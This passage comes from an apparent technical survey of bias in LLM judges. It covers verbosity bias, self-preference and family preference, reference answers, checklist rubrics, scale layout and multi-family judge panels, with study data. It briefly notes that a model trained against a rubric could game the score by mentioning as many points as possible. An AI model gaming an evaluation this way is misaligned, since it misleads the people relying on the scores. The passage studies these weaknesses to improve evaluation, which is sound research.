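Raters could also decline to give a verdict if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never declined. They may have had the expertise to judge every answer, or they may have relied on the reference when they didn't, despite the instruction. If they did rely on it, they would be most likely to reject a correct synonym on the hardest questions.

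### What a reference can do about length

There is little direct evidence on whether references reduce verbosity bias. The MT-Bench mathematics test measured correctness, and the clinical answers were too short for length to matter. The nine strategies in Soumik's study included a reference-guided one, but the table of length scores covers only the baseline, reasoning and combined strategies.

A reference answer should help when the longer answer is wrong. On LLMBar's Catalonia question, a judge given the reference "there was an independence referendum" could see that the long, wrong answer doesn't mention the referendum.

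A reference answer should reduce bias much less when both answers are right. Suppose the reference for the egg question is "ten minutes from when the water boils, then cold water". Both the short answer and the padded one match it. The judge still has to choose between them or declare a tie, and it can still prefer the padded answer for the same reason as before.

These two effects could make a reference look better than it is. Suppose a judge makes 20 errors on 50 pairs where humans preferred the shorter answer and 5 on 50 where they preferred the longer one. On Saito and colleagues' measure, its verbosity bias is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. A reference then corrects 12 of the first 20 errors, all in pairs where the longer answer was factually wrong, and 2 of the other 5. The bias falls to 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. But if the remaining errors come from padding, the judge still favors padding as much as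 before, and its score on Soumik's padded pairs wouldn't change. A test of references should therefore include pairs in which both answers are correct.

Formatting raises the same difficulty, and it may be worst where references are easiest to supply. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred Markdown to plain prose every time on mathematics and reasoning questions, scoring +1.00. They scored +0.90 and +1.00 on factual questions, but only +0.25 and 0 on creative writing, where a single reference makes little sense. The paired answers had the same content, so both would agree equally well with any reference. The tests used only ten questions per topic, each shown in both orders, but they suggest that a correct reference won't remove a judge's preference for certain formatting.

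### Self-preference with the reference in view

For self-preference, the German clinical study provides the most useful evidence, because five of its nine judges had also written answers. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge with judges from other families on the same answers:

Δ = average of [ judge's mark − mean mark from judges outside its family ]

A mark is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. If a judge passes 60% of its own answers and the outside judges pass 50% of them, Δ is +10 percentage points. The same formula measures family preference when the answers come from another model in the judge's family.

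Four of the five judges rated their own answers more favorably than outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 points. Qwen3-4B rated its own answers less favorably, by 4.4 points. In five of the six pairings of a judge with another model from its family, the judge also rated the other model's answers more favorably than outside judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rated Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers less favorably, by 6.2 points. All eleven 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

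Differences of this size can change a ranking. The physicians marked 66.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct and 56.6% of GPT-5 Nano's. A judge that added ten points only to GPT-5 Nano's score would rank it first.

However, these figures probably don't reflect self-preference alone. As Philipp and colleagues point out, every judge saw the same answers, so the comparison rules out differences in answer quality. But it doesn't account for how lenient each judge is in general. A similar comparison worked in Awuni and colleagues' pairwise experiment because every judge had the same total support to distribute. Here, a judge can pass any number of answers. If its pass rate is ten points higher than the outside judges' for every model's answers, its Δ is +10 without any favouritism. Qwen3-4B's negative score could likewise mean that it is strict with every model.

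The remedy is to calculate the same difference for answers from unrelated models and subtract it:

self-preference = Δ(own answers) − Δ(unrelated models' answers)

A stricter check would compare how often each judge passed its own incorrect answers with how often it passed incorrect answers from unrelated models. The data also allow this, since the physicians reached a consensus on 98% of the answers. Even then, a model that filled a gap with the wrong term may still accept that term when it acts as judge.

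We also can't tell from the study whether the reference reduced self-preference, because every judge had one. The results do suggest that a reference used as a hint isn't enough to remove it. The differences may be larger than they would be elsewhere, because the judges were told not to grade against the reference and the researchers deliberately chose 80% of the questions from cases where no candidate had reproduced it word for word. Those cases leave a judge the most room for interpretation.

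According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of *No Free Labels*, human-written references also reduced self-preference. This account is second-hand, but the result is plausible because a judge that can see the right answer should reject more of its own mistakes. It should also reject more of other models' mistakes, so the test would need Roytburg and colleagues' control to show that the judge had become fairer.

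### How the bias can move to the reference

A judge that compares answers with a reference may start to reward answers that resemble it in wording, in length or in the mistakes that the reference's writer tends to make. Direct measurements of this shift are hard to find, so the arguments below are inferences from how judges behave in other experiments.

A reference answer could plausibly bias the judge toward answers with similar wording. Several experiments suggest that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, and a language model gives a higher probability to phrases already in its prompt. If a GPT model wrote the reference, candidates that write like GPT models would therefore benefit, even with a Llama model as the judge. The judge's preference for its own style might shrink, so a test that measured only self-preference would show an improvement despite the new bias.

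A reference answer could shift the judge's length preference in either direction. A judge with a one-line reference may treat anything longer as unnecessary, while one with a four-paragraph reference may treat a one-line answer as incomplete. One can test this by judging the same padded pairs twice, with a short and a long reference that contain the same facts. Suppose the length score is +0.30 without a reference, −0.10 with the short one and +0.50 with the long one. The judge has started to favor answers close in length to the reference, but averaging the last two scores would hide this, because the result of +0.20 looks like a modest improvement.

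The third problem is shared mistakes, and it is most serious when the judge writes the reference and is also a candidate. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong as a candidate and repeats 24 of those mistakes when it writes the references. A rival also gets 30 questions wrong, but only 4 of its wrong answers match the references. A judge that passes whatever matches the reference will pass 24 of its own wrong answers and 4 of the rival's. It would score 6 on Pombal and colleagues' ratio, which compares how often a judge overlooks its own failures with how often it overlooks those of others, and where 1 means no self-preference.

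This judge can be biased without recognising its own writing or finding it familiar, so hiding the authors' names or swapping in synonyms wouldn't help. Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test supports this, because their judges still favoured answers that made the same claims as their own after paraphrasing had removed the differences in style. A reference from a stronger model could likewise favour other models in that model's family, to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

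A human-written reference avoids this problem. The German study used one, a set of flashcards that no candidate had written, so mistakes shared by a candidate and the reference are unlikely to explain the differences that Philipp and colleagues measured.

Human references still have a length and a style, so one precaution is to give the judge several references that differ in both. Philipp and colleagues mention MORQA, a multilingual set of medical questions with multiple expert-written answers. If the references include both "vitamin K" and "phylloquinone", a judge has less reason to reject either. Nobody can list every acceptable answer to an open-ended question, but even two references would show the judge that the wording can vary.

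A model could also correct each candidate's answer to produce a reference for that answer. The reference would then have roughly the same length and wording as the original, so the two would differ mostly in the corrections. But any mistake the model misses stays in the reference, where it looks like confirmation that the candidate was right. Padding could also remain unless the model were told to cut it.

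Another option is to reduce the reference to the facts that a correct answer must contain. For the egg question, these might be the cooking time, when to start timing and the cold water. The judge then has no model wording or length to compare answers against, but someone still has to decide which facts are essential.

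## Judging against a rubric

A list of the facts a correct answer must contain is a simple rubric. Rubrics can also cover tone, safety, length or anything else a person can write down, so they suit open-ended questions for which a single reference answer is not enough.

How much a rubric restrains the judge depends on who combines the criteria. With an *overall-score rubric*, the judge reads the criteria, weighs them as it sees fit and returns one number or one winner. Soumik's rubric worked this way, since the judge named the winner in a separate field and could depart from its own scores. With a *checklist*, the judge only answers yes or no to each criterion, and a program adds up the points:

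score = (points for the criteria that the answer meets) / (all positive points)

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with checklists of human-written criteria. In the version that Pombal and colleagues used, the judge marks one criterion at a time and is not given that criterion's point value.

A preference for long answers can affect the result whenever the judge has to form an overall impression. With a checklist, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion instead, so the preference matters only if it changes individual verdicts or if the criteria themselves favour long answers.

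### How a checklist treats long answers

The earlier egg question had a short answer and a padded one. A third, broad answer could give the same instruction, explain how to adjust for egg size and peel the egg, and then add several paragraphs on storage. The points below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Short | Padded | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct time | +4 | yes | yes | yes |
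| States when to start timing | +2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions cooling | +2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains how to adjust for egg size | +1 | no | no | yes |
| Explains how to peel the egg | +1 | no | no | yes |
| Is overly verbose | −2 | no | yes | yes |
| *Total without the verbosity criterion* | | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| *Total with it* | | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The padded answer gains nothing from the positive criteria because they give no extra credit for repeating a point, which is an advantage over an overall score. The broad answer does gain points, and without the verbosity criterion it wins by two. Whether it should win depends on whether the user wanted to know about peeling, which the person who wrote the rubric decided in advance. The 2-point penalty makes the broad answer tie with the short one. A 1-point penalty would let it win, and a 3-point penalty would make it lose.

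The verbosity penalty is the same for a slightly wordy answer as for a very long one, so an answer that already counts as verbose can keep growing without losing more points. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't measure how well an answer makes a point. On a rubric of 20 equal criteria, an answer that briefly mentions 15 scores 0.75, while one that explains 10 properly scores 0.5. A model trained to raise this score could learn to mention as many points as possible.

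Negative criteria are easy to misread because meeting one is bad. The HealthBench prompt includes a warning about this, with "Is overly verbose" as the example. If the answer is concise, the judge should mark that criterion as not met. A judge that confused "met" with "good" would deduct points from concise answers instead of wordy ones.

### Padded answers under a detailed rubric

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how judges score padded answers when given a detailed rubric. They were interested in automated checks on telecom support chatbots, but they used general questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite good answers to 50 questions, producing 11 versions of each answer, each meant to exploit a different bias. One version was verbose, another added a factual error, and another cited irrelevant or incorrect authorities.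 The judges then gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10, using a prompt that listed the criteria and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-4o, from 2024, gave the clean answers an average score of 9.12 and the verbose ones 8.78. The other judges included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and three smaller models fine-tuned to judge. Most of them also scored the verbose answers slightly lower. Factual errors lowered scores far more. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 4.00, Claude's from 8.96 to 3.22 and GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38.

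A small deduction for padding is desirable, but the test makes a preference for length hard to detect. The clean answers already averaged about 9 out of 10 with GPT-4o, Claude and GPT-5.1, so a judge that favored longer answers had little room to score them higher. The researchers had also picked the 50 questions whose clean answers GPT-4o scored highest, and they kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o still gave it a high score, generally at least 9. It is hard to see how answers with factual errors passed that filter and then averaged 4.00 with the same model, unless the filter used a different prompt.

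Only judges with the detailed rubric scored the padded answers, too, so the rubric may not be responsible for the good result. Gao and colleagues did compare the rubric with a bare request to "score this answer from 1 to 10", but on different answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 50 clean answers or on 50 of the rewritten ones, then had GPT-4o score each version's answers to three sets of questions.

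| Questions | Lead of the clean-trained model, bare prompt | Lead with the detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| JudgeLM validation set (open-ended) | 0.40 | 1.17 |

The rubric nearly halved the lead on one set and almost tripled it on another, so the penalty for biased answers looks less stable across the two prompts than Gao and colleagues say. The rewritten answers also mixed several biases, so the comparison can't isolate verbosity. It shows at most that a judge with a detailed rubric can avoid rewarding padding. In Soumik's pairwise tests, by contrast, four of five judges preferred padded answers more strongly when the prompt combined a rubric with reasoning and a position swap. The two results may differ because a pairwise judge sees the short and long versions side by side, or because Soumik's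 criteria included completeness and depth.

### Self-preference when a program can check the criteria

A strict criterion such as "contains no commas" should leave a judge no room to favor its own answers, unlike a vague one such as "explains the risks clearly." Pombal and colleagues tested whether strict criteria remove self-preference, using 12 models from 2025 that each served as both judge and candidate.

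IFEval supplied 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as the one about commas. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden tests, and each criterion was whether the code passes one of those tests. The judge had to decide by reading the text, and the researchers could compare its verdict with the result of the automatic check.

As in their recognition tests, they measure how often a judge passes its own failures, divided by how often it passes those of unrelated models on average. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated. A separate family ratio uses their failures in the numerator instead of the judge's own. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models corrects for leniency, since a lenient judge passes failures from every model. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of other models', so its ratio is only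 1.03.

That example also shows that a ratio near 1 doesn't mean a judge is good. Gemma 3 4B treated the candidates alike because it marked almost every criterion as met. The 12 candidates failed only about 10% of the IFEval criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have been right about 90% of the time. At default settings, only GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B were more accurate than that, at 91% each.

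The table gives the ratio for each judge. An asterisk marks a value whose 95% interval is entirely above 1. HealthBench, which has no checkable answers, is discussed again below.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54* | 1.16* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 1.03 | 1.10* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17* | 0.80 |
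| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21* | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06* |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71* | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |

Checkable criteria clearly didn't remove self-preference on programming tasks, where eight of the 12 judges were more lenient with their own failures. The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so, and the ratios for strong models are very uncertain because those models failed so few criteria.

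Family preference looked similar. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio for failures by GPT-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, was 11.91. When GPT-oss-120B judged GPT-5, the ratio was 8.95, which means it overlooked GPT-5's failures more readily than its own. This could be because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot, since simple self-favouritism wouldn't predict it.

#### Why GPT-5's ratio is so large

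GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38%, but on average only 1.9% of the failures of unrelated models. Its ratio of 20 is so high because the second rate is so low. If that rate had been 5% and the first unchanged, the ratio would have been 7.6. The table gives both the ratio and the difference between the two rates for four judges.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference in points |
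|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |

GPT-5 is the most partial judge by both ratio and difference, but Llama 4 Maverick ranks seventh of the 12 by ratio and second by difference. Neither measure accounts for how often a model fails. GPT-5 passed about 94% of the tests, so the 128 failures it overlooked would have raised its own score by only 2.3 points.

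#### Controls for difficulty

A strong model's mistakes may be subtle and therefore harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues estimated how hard each candidate's solution was to judge from the average accuracy of all 12 judges on it. Of GPT-5's failed tests, 65% belonged to solutions on which the judges averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, which is much weaker at programming. So difficulty could account for at least part of GPT-5's ratio.

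To remove that part, the researchers recalculated the ratio among solutions of similar difficulty. The table gives the results for three judges, with the hardest solutions at the top and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Average accuracy of the 12 judges | GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 13.7 (9.9–19.3) | 1.1 (0.6–1.8) | 1.9 (1.6–2.1) |
| 60–70% | 14.7 (8.9–21.5) | 2.0 (0.8–3.2) | 1.3 (1.1–1.6) |
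| 70–80% | 7.4 (1.5–15.6) | 4.0 (1.5–7.3) | 2.1 (1.5–2.9) |
| 80–90% | 0 | 7.4 (1.3–21.1) | 2.8 (0.9–5.2) |

With the control, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed far above 1, except on the easiest solutions, where GPT-5 missed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B no longer showed clear self-preference on the harder solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio hardly changed.

A stricter control used only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed, so the criterion was identical and only the code differed. Roytburg and colleagues devised a similar control for wrong answers. GPT-5 was still 7.1 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as GPT-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests, and the intervals are wide, but the lowest bound is 3.1.

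This is some of the best evidence that a strong recent judge is especially likely to overlook its own errors. It doesn't show why, since GPT-5 may simply have misread a problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it. A precise criterion doesn't prevent that, because the judge still has to work out whether the code meets it. On tests like these, running the code avoids the problem.

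#### Longer answers

Self-preference also varied with length. Pombal and colleagues sorted answers into quarters by length and pooled the 12 judges. On HealthBench the ratio rose steadily, from 0.96 for the shortest quarter to 1.10 for the longest. On LiveCodeBench it went from 0.90 to 5.32, and on IFEval it showed no trend. The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. The ratio compares how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats others', so it doesn't measure verbosity bias. Still, a judge's marks for its own long answers probably deserve extra suspicion, even when no criterion in the rubric favours length.

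### Checklists, direct scoring and pairwise comparison

A checklist might still be an improvement on the alternatives. Pombal and colleagues had nine open judges, without GPT-5 or the two Claude models, assess the same IFEval answers in four ways:

- one criterion at a time;
- all the criteria at once, with a verdict on each;
- a direct score, which here was the fraction of criteria met;
- a pairwise comparison in both orders.

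Each prompt included the criteria. To compare the methods on one scale, the researchers took the pairs in which one answer should lose according to the program's verdicts, and counted how often the judge called that answer tied or better. For instance, if the first answer meets one of three criteria and the second meets all three, a judge that calls them equal has overestimated the first.

Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with checklists or direct scoring, which showed about the same amount. This is possibly because a judge can recognize its own answer more easily when it is shown beside another model's. Marking criteria one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking them all at once, perhaps because a failure is easier to explain away on its own.

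The similarity between checklists and direct scoring isn't very surprising, because a judge that reports "2/3" has to count criteria, which is close to filling in a checklist. The experiment didn't include an ordinary 1-to-10 score for general quality, which leaves more to the judge's taste. It also left out GPT-5, the judge with the highest ratio on all three benchmarks, so we can't tell how much that judge would gain from a change of method.

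When judges using the one-at-a-time checklist overestimated their own answers on IFEval, 88% to 98% of the errors turned a loss into a tie, and few turned a loss into a win. These errors still move the model up in a ranking that counts a tie as half a win.

### Medical criteria that need judgment

HealthBench is closer to everyday use. It has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, which range from factual accuracy to tone. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. The judges were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

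To see what self-preference does to final scores, they calculated for each judge and candidate

D(j, g) = [judge's score for g − reference score for g] − [the same difference averaged over all candidates]

The second bracket removes general leniency, which the German clinical study in the previous section did not do. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than its scoring of the other candidates would predict (95% interval 4.1 to 5.2). The difference was 10.9 points for Gemma 3 4B, 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and close to zero for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. Gemma 3 27B scored itself 1.1 points lower than predicted.

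GPT-5's bonus wouldn't have changed its rank, because it scored 71.2 by the reference, well ahead of GPT-oss-120B on 63.0. But the next models were close together, with Qwen3 235B on 60.5 and Gemma 3 27B on 58.6, so a bonus of the same size would have lifted Gemma from fourth place to second.

The reference is made up of model opinions, so a judge that votes in it is partly compared with itself. Leaving each judge's family out of the vote raised GPT-oss-120B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. GPT-oss-120B had looked neutral only because its own verdicts helped define the reference. The other ten judges' ratios barely changed.

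The choice of comparison models also affects the ratio. Against candidates of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, still clearly above 1. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, so both crossed 1. Ratios this close to 1 don't reliably show the direction of a judge's bias.

#### Which criteria are most exposed

The researchers then fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts on criteria where a judge could have been too generous. They used it to estimate how much more likely a judge was to overlook a fault in its own answer, and whether this depended on the type of criterion.

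HealthBench sorts its criteria by theme and by the quality they measure. Authorship mattered more in the communication theme, where its effect on the odds was 6.5 times as large as for criteria without a theme, though the interval runs from 1.1 to 38, so the size is very uncertain. The figures for emergency referrals and global health, about 2.2 and 2.1, are more certain. The effect of authorship did not detectably vary with the quality measured, such as completeness, communication quality or instruction-following. The result for the communication theme therefore doesn't prove that authorship matters more for criteria about tone or clarity.

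Negative criteria were also more prone to self-preference bias, which matters for any rubric that tries to control length with a criterion like "overly verbose". A judge is more likely to miss such a fault in its own answer, though the effect was small, changing the odds by about 8%. In the egg example, missing the fault would give the padded answer its two points back.

Removing criteria on which judges disagreed lowered self-preference on IFEval. A developer could use several judges once to identify and remove unclear criteria, then run the rubric with a single judge. The risk is that judges disagree most on the difficult criteria, which may be the ones that separate the best candidates. Pombal and colleagues also had the five judges vote on each criterion, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

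### Comparing answers one dimension at a time

Yang and colleagues kept pairwise comparison and added a rubric to make it fairer. Under their usual prompt, the judge picks the better of two answers and replies with only a single letter. Under the new prompt, it first chooses A or B on each of five dimensions: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.

Judging each dimension separately is meant to limit the influence of style. A judge that favors its own writing style may prefer its own answer on clarity and depth, but style should matter less when it separately judges which answer is more accurate. If the final verdict goes to the answer that wins at least three dimensions, a preference that affects only two can't decide the outcome alone.

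The paper describes a majority vote over the five dimensions, but the judges may not have worked this way. The published prompt tells the judge to base its final decision on "overall quality" and to output only one letter. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, there were no five votes to count, only a rubric for an overall score that the judge could follow or ignore.

The test used the same β as before and four judges from 2025, all of which had shown self-preference: LongCat-Flash-Chat (+0.307), DeepSeek-V3.2 (+0.226), Gemma 3 12B (+0.181) and Gemma 3 27B (+0.152). All four scores fell, giving the average reduction of 31.5% mentioned earlier. Asking for an explanation before the verdict was less effective and in some cases slightly raised the score.

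The scores fell unevenly across the four models. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, to about +0.09, which is much more than the average. The other three must have fallen by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. A reduction of that size would leave DeepSeek-V3.2 at about +0.18 to +0.20. Gemma 3 12B, one of the four, had also failed the researchers' competence check because it picked the clearly better answer in 78% of cases, below the 80% threshold.

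Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers, so the new prompt probably didn't just add noise. But Yang and colleagues tested the prompt only on judges that favour their own answers, so we don't know how it would affect a judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly preferred other models' answers.

The prompt could also shift the bias towards length. For depth, the judge has to pick the answer with more "comprehensive coverage", which will usually be the longer one. It can't declare a tie on any dimension, so it also has to pick a winner on accuracy and relevance between the short and padded egg answers, which are equal on both. Even a slight preference for length could decide those choices. The researchers didn't measure length preference, so this is a guess, but it would be worth running the prompt on padded pairs before adopting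 it.

### Biases that the scoring scale adds

A rubric's layout, as well as its meaning, can affect a judge's scores. Many overall-score rubrics describe each score, from 1 for a poor answer to 5 for an excellent one. The judge is then in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favour an option because of its position in the list or its label.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed these details while keeping the answers the same. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. Their five judges date from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores on 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench, a set of varied writing and reasoning tasks.

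| Judge | 1 to 5 | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.510 |

Most of the changes are slight, but smaller judges can be much less consistent. On 320 answers from another set, Vicuna Bench, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores and GPT-4.1's dropped from 0.664 to 0.550 when the score descriptions were listed from 5 to 1, and to 0.514 when they were in random order.

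For large judges, Li and colleagues recommend listing the highest score first or using labels other than ordinary numbers, but the evidence is thin. Listing the highest score first helped all five judges in the table, but on a second set with human scores it made a clear difference only for GPT-4o and slightly hurt two of the others. They also advise against random order, although it gave GPT-4o its best result in the table. It is safer to choose one format, check it against human scores for the judge in question, and use it for every candidate.

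This experiment didn't test the effect of the order of separate criteria. When a judge marks a whole checklist at once, an early verdict might influence later ones. Marking each criterion in a separate call prevents this, but it costs more and, if Pombal and colleagues' result on IFEval holds elsewhere, slightly increases self-preference.

#### Reference answers that carry a score

Some rubrics include an example answer and the score it deserves, to show the judge how to use the scale. Li and colleagues tried examples at every level from 1 to 5 on FLASK, a set of 2,001 answers with human scores. The examples changed the judges' behaviour more than the order or the labels did. With an example worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the answer under evaluation a similar score. With an example worth 5, they didn't do this, and agreement with humans was generally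 highest. DeepSeek-V3, which had given more than half of all answers a 5 without an example, scored less generously.

The scores may have fallen because of the example's text rather than the number attached to it. The examples scored 5 came with the dataset, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker ones on request, so the text changed along with the score. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate the two effects.

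Neither problem favours a particular candidate by itself. If a layout lowers every score by half a point, the ranking stays the same. Bunched scores do more harm, because a judge that gives nearly every answer a 3 doesn't separate good answers from mediocre ones. Small preferences for length or familiar wording may then decide the order. Li and colleagues suggest running several versions of the scale and combining the scores, but they didn't test whether this works.

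## Panels of judges from different model families

A panel puts the same question to several judges and combines their verdicts. If the judges come from different model families, the result should depend less on any one judge's preferences, but a panel does little to reduce a preference that most of its judges share.

### Voting and averaging

The judges on a panel usually work separately, and each gets the same prompt it would get if it were the only judge. A program then combines their results, normally by taking a majority vote on verdicts (such as correct or incorrect) and averaging scores.

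Averaging and majority voting treat a dissenting judge differently. Suppose three judges score the padded egg answer 6, 6 and 9. The average is 7, so the judge biased toward padding has raised the score by a point. If the judges instead vote between the padded answer and the short one, and only that judge picks the padded one, its bias has no effect. But if the other two judges disagree with each other, its vote decides the result.

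A vote can also fail to produce a winner, for example when three judges return A, B and a tie. Developers should choose a rule for such cases before they look at the results.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

Much of the work on panels builds on *Replacing Judges with Juries*, in which Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different families. Their panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers worked at Cohere, which also made two of the models being judged and employed the human annotators.

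Most of the tests used factual questions with reference answers. Candidates looked up evidence and answered, and each judge decided whether the answer was correct, with the majority verdict counting. The researchers measured human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a judge and a human agree on 90% of answers and chance would give 60%, κ is 0.75. The table lists κ for three sets of questions.

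| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small judges | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it never led the best of its own small judges by more than 0.014, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA.

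GPT-4's prompt also explains much of its poor result on Natural Questions. Verga and colleagues suspected GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to "overthink", its κ rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed almost three quarters of the panel's lead.

The researchers also tested the panel on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, where a judge compares each candidate's answer with one from GPT-4. They averaged the judges' scores because three judges using a five-point scale often produced no majority. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on the order of pairs, was 0.778 between the panel's ranking and Chatbot Arena's. It was 0.667 for GPT-4 and 0.730 for GPT-3.5, the best single judge by this measure. The study describes nine candidates, which form 36 pairs. If all nine were ranked,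 the panel ordered about four pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 about six.

#### Favour towards the judges' own models

Verga and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing the accuracy that each judge gave a candidate with the accuracy that humans gave it on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, two sets of questions that require several searches. On Bamboogle, the models that served as judges scored themselves more generously than the other judges did. On Arena Hard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, though that version ranked fourth on Chatbot Arena.

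The panel's differences from the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the smallest of any judge. GPT-3.5 had the largest, at 6.1. The panel therefore treated candidates more evenly, but we can't tell how much of this came from reduced favouritism, because pooling judges also reduces errors unrelated to who wrote an answer. A more direct test would check whether the panel favoured candidates from its members' families over the two Mistral candidates, since no Mistral model was on the panel.

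#### Cost

At 2024 prices, the three judges together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30. The saving came from using small models, since any one of them would have cost less than the panel. A panel of large judges costs more than a single large judge, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost.

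### How averaging redistributes family preference

Suppose a panel has one judge from each of k families, and each judge adds d to the scores of its own family's candidates. A candidate from one of these families gets the bonus from one judge and nothing from the others, so its average bonus is

(d + 0 + … + 0) / k = d/k

A candidate from any other family gets no bonus.

Awuni and colleagues estimated d at 0.067 by comparing how different judges treated the same candidate. A single judge would therefore give its own family an advantage of 6.7 percentage points, while a panel of four judges from different families gives each of those families about 1.7 points (0.067/4). These bonuses cancel when two of the four families compete, but all four gain an undeserved advantage over a candidate from a family outside the panel.

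The true figure is probably a little lower for pairwise comparison. A judge that favours its own family in a pair also takes support away from the opponent, which widens the gap that Awuni and colleagues measured. If a judge shifts each such comparison by e, the measured gap among four families is 4e/3. For a gap of 0.067, e is about 0.050, and the panel's bonus against an outsider is about 1.3 points.

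Even that could affect a close ranking. In a May 2026 snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points. The two measures aren't the same, so this is only a rough comparison.

The bonuses don't cancel exactly between represented families either, because some judges favour models from their own family more than others do. The estimated bonus was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama. With four judges, Gemma would still have an advantage over Llama of about (0.084 − 0.034)/4, or 1.3 points.

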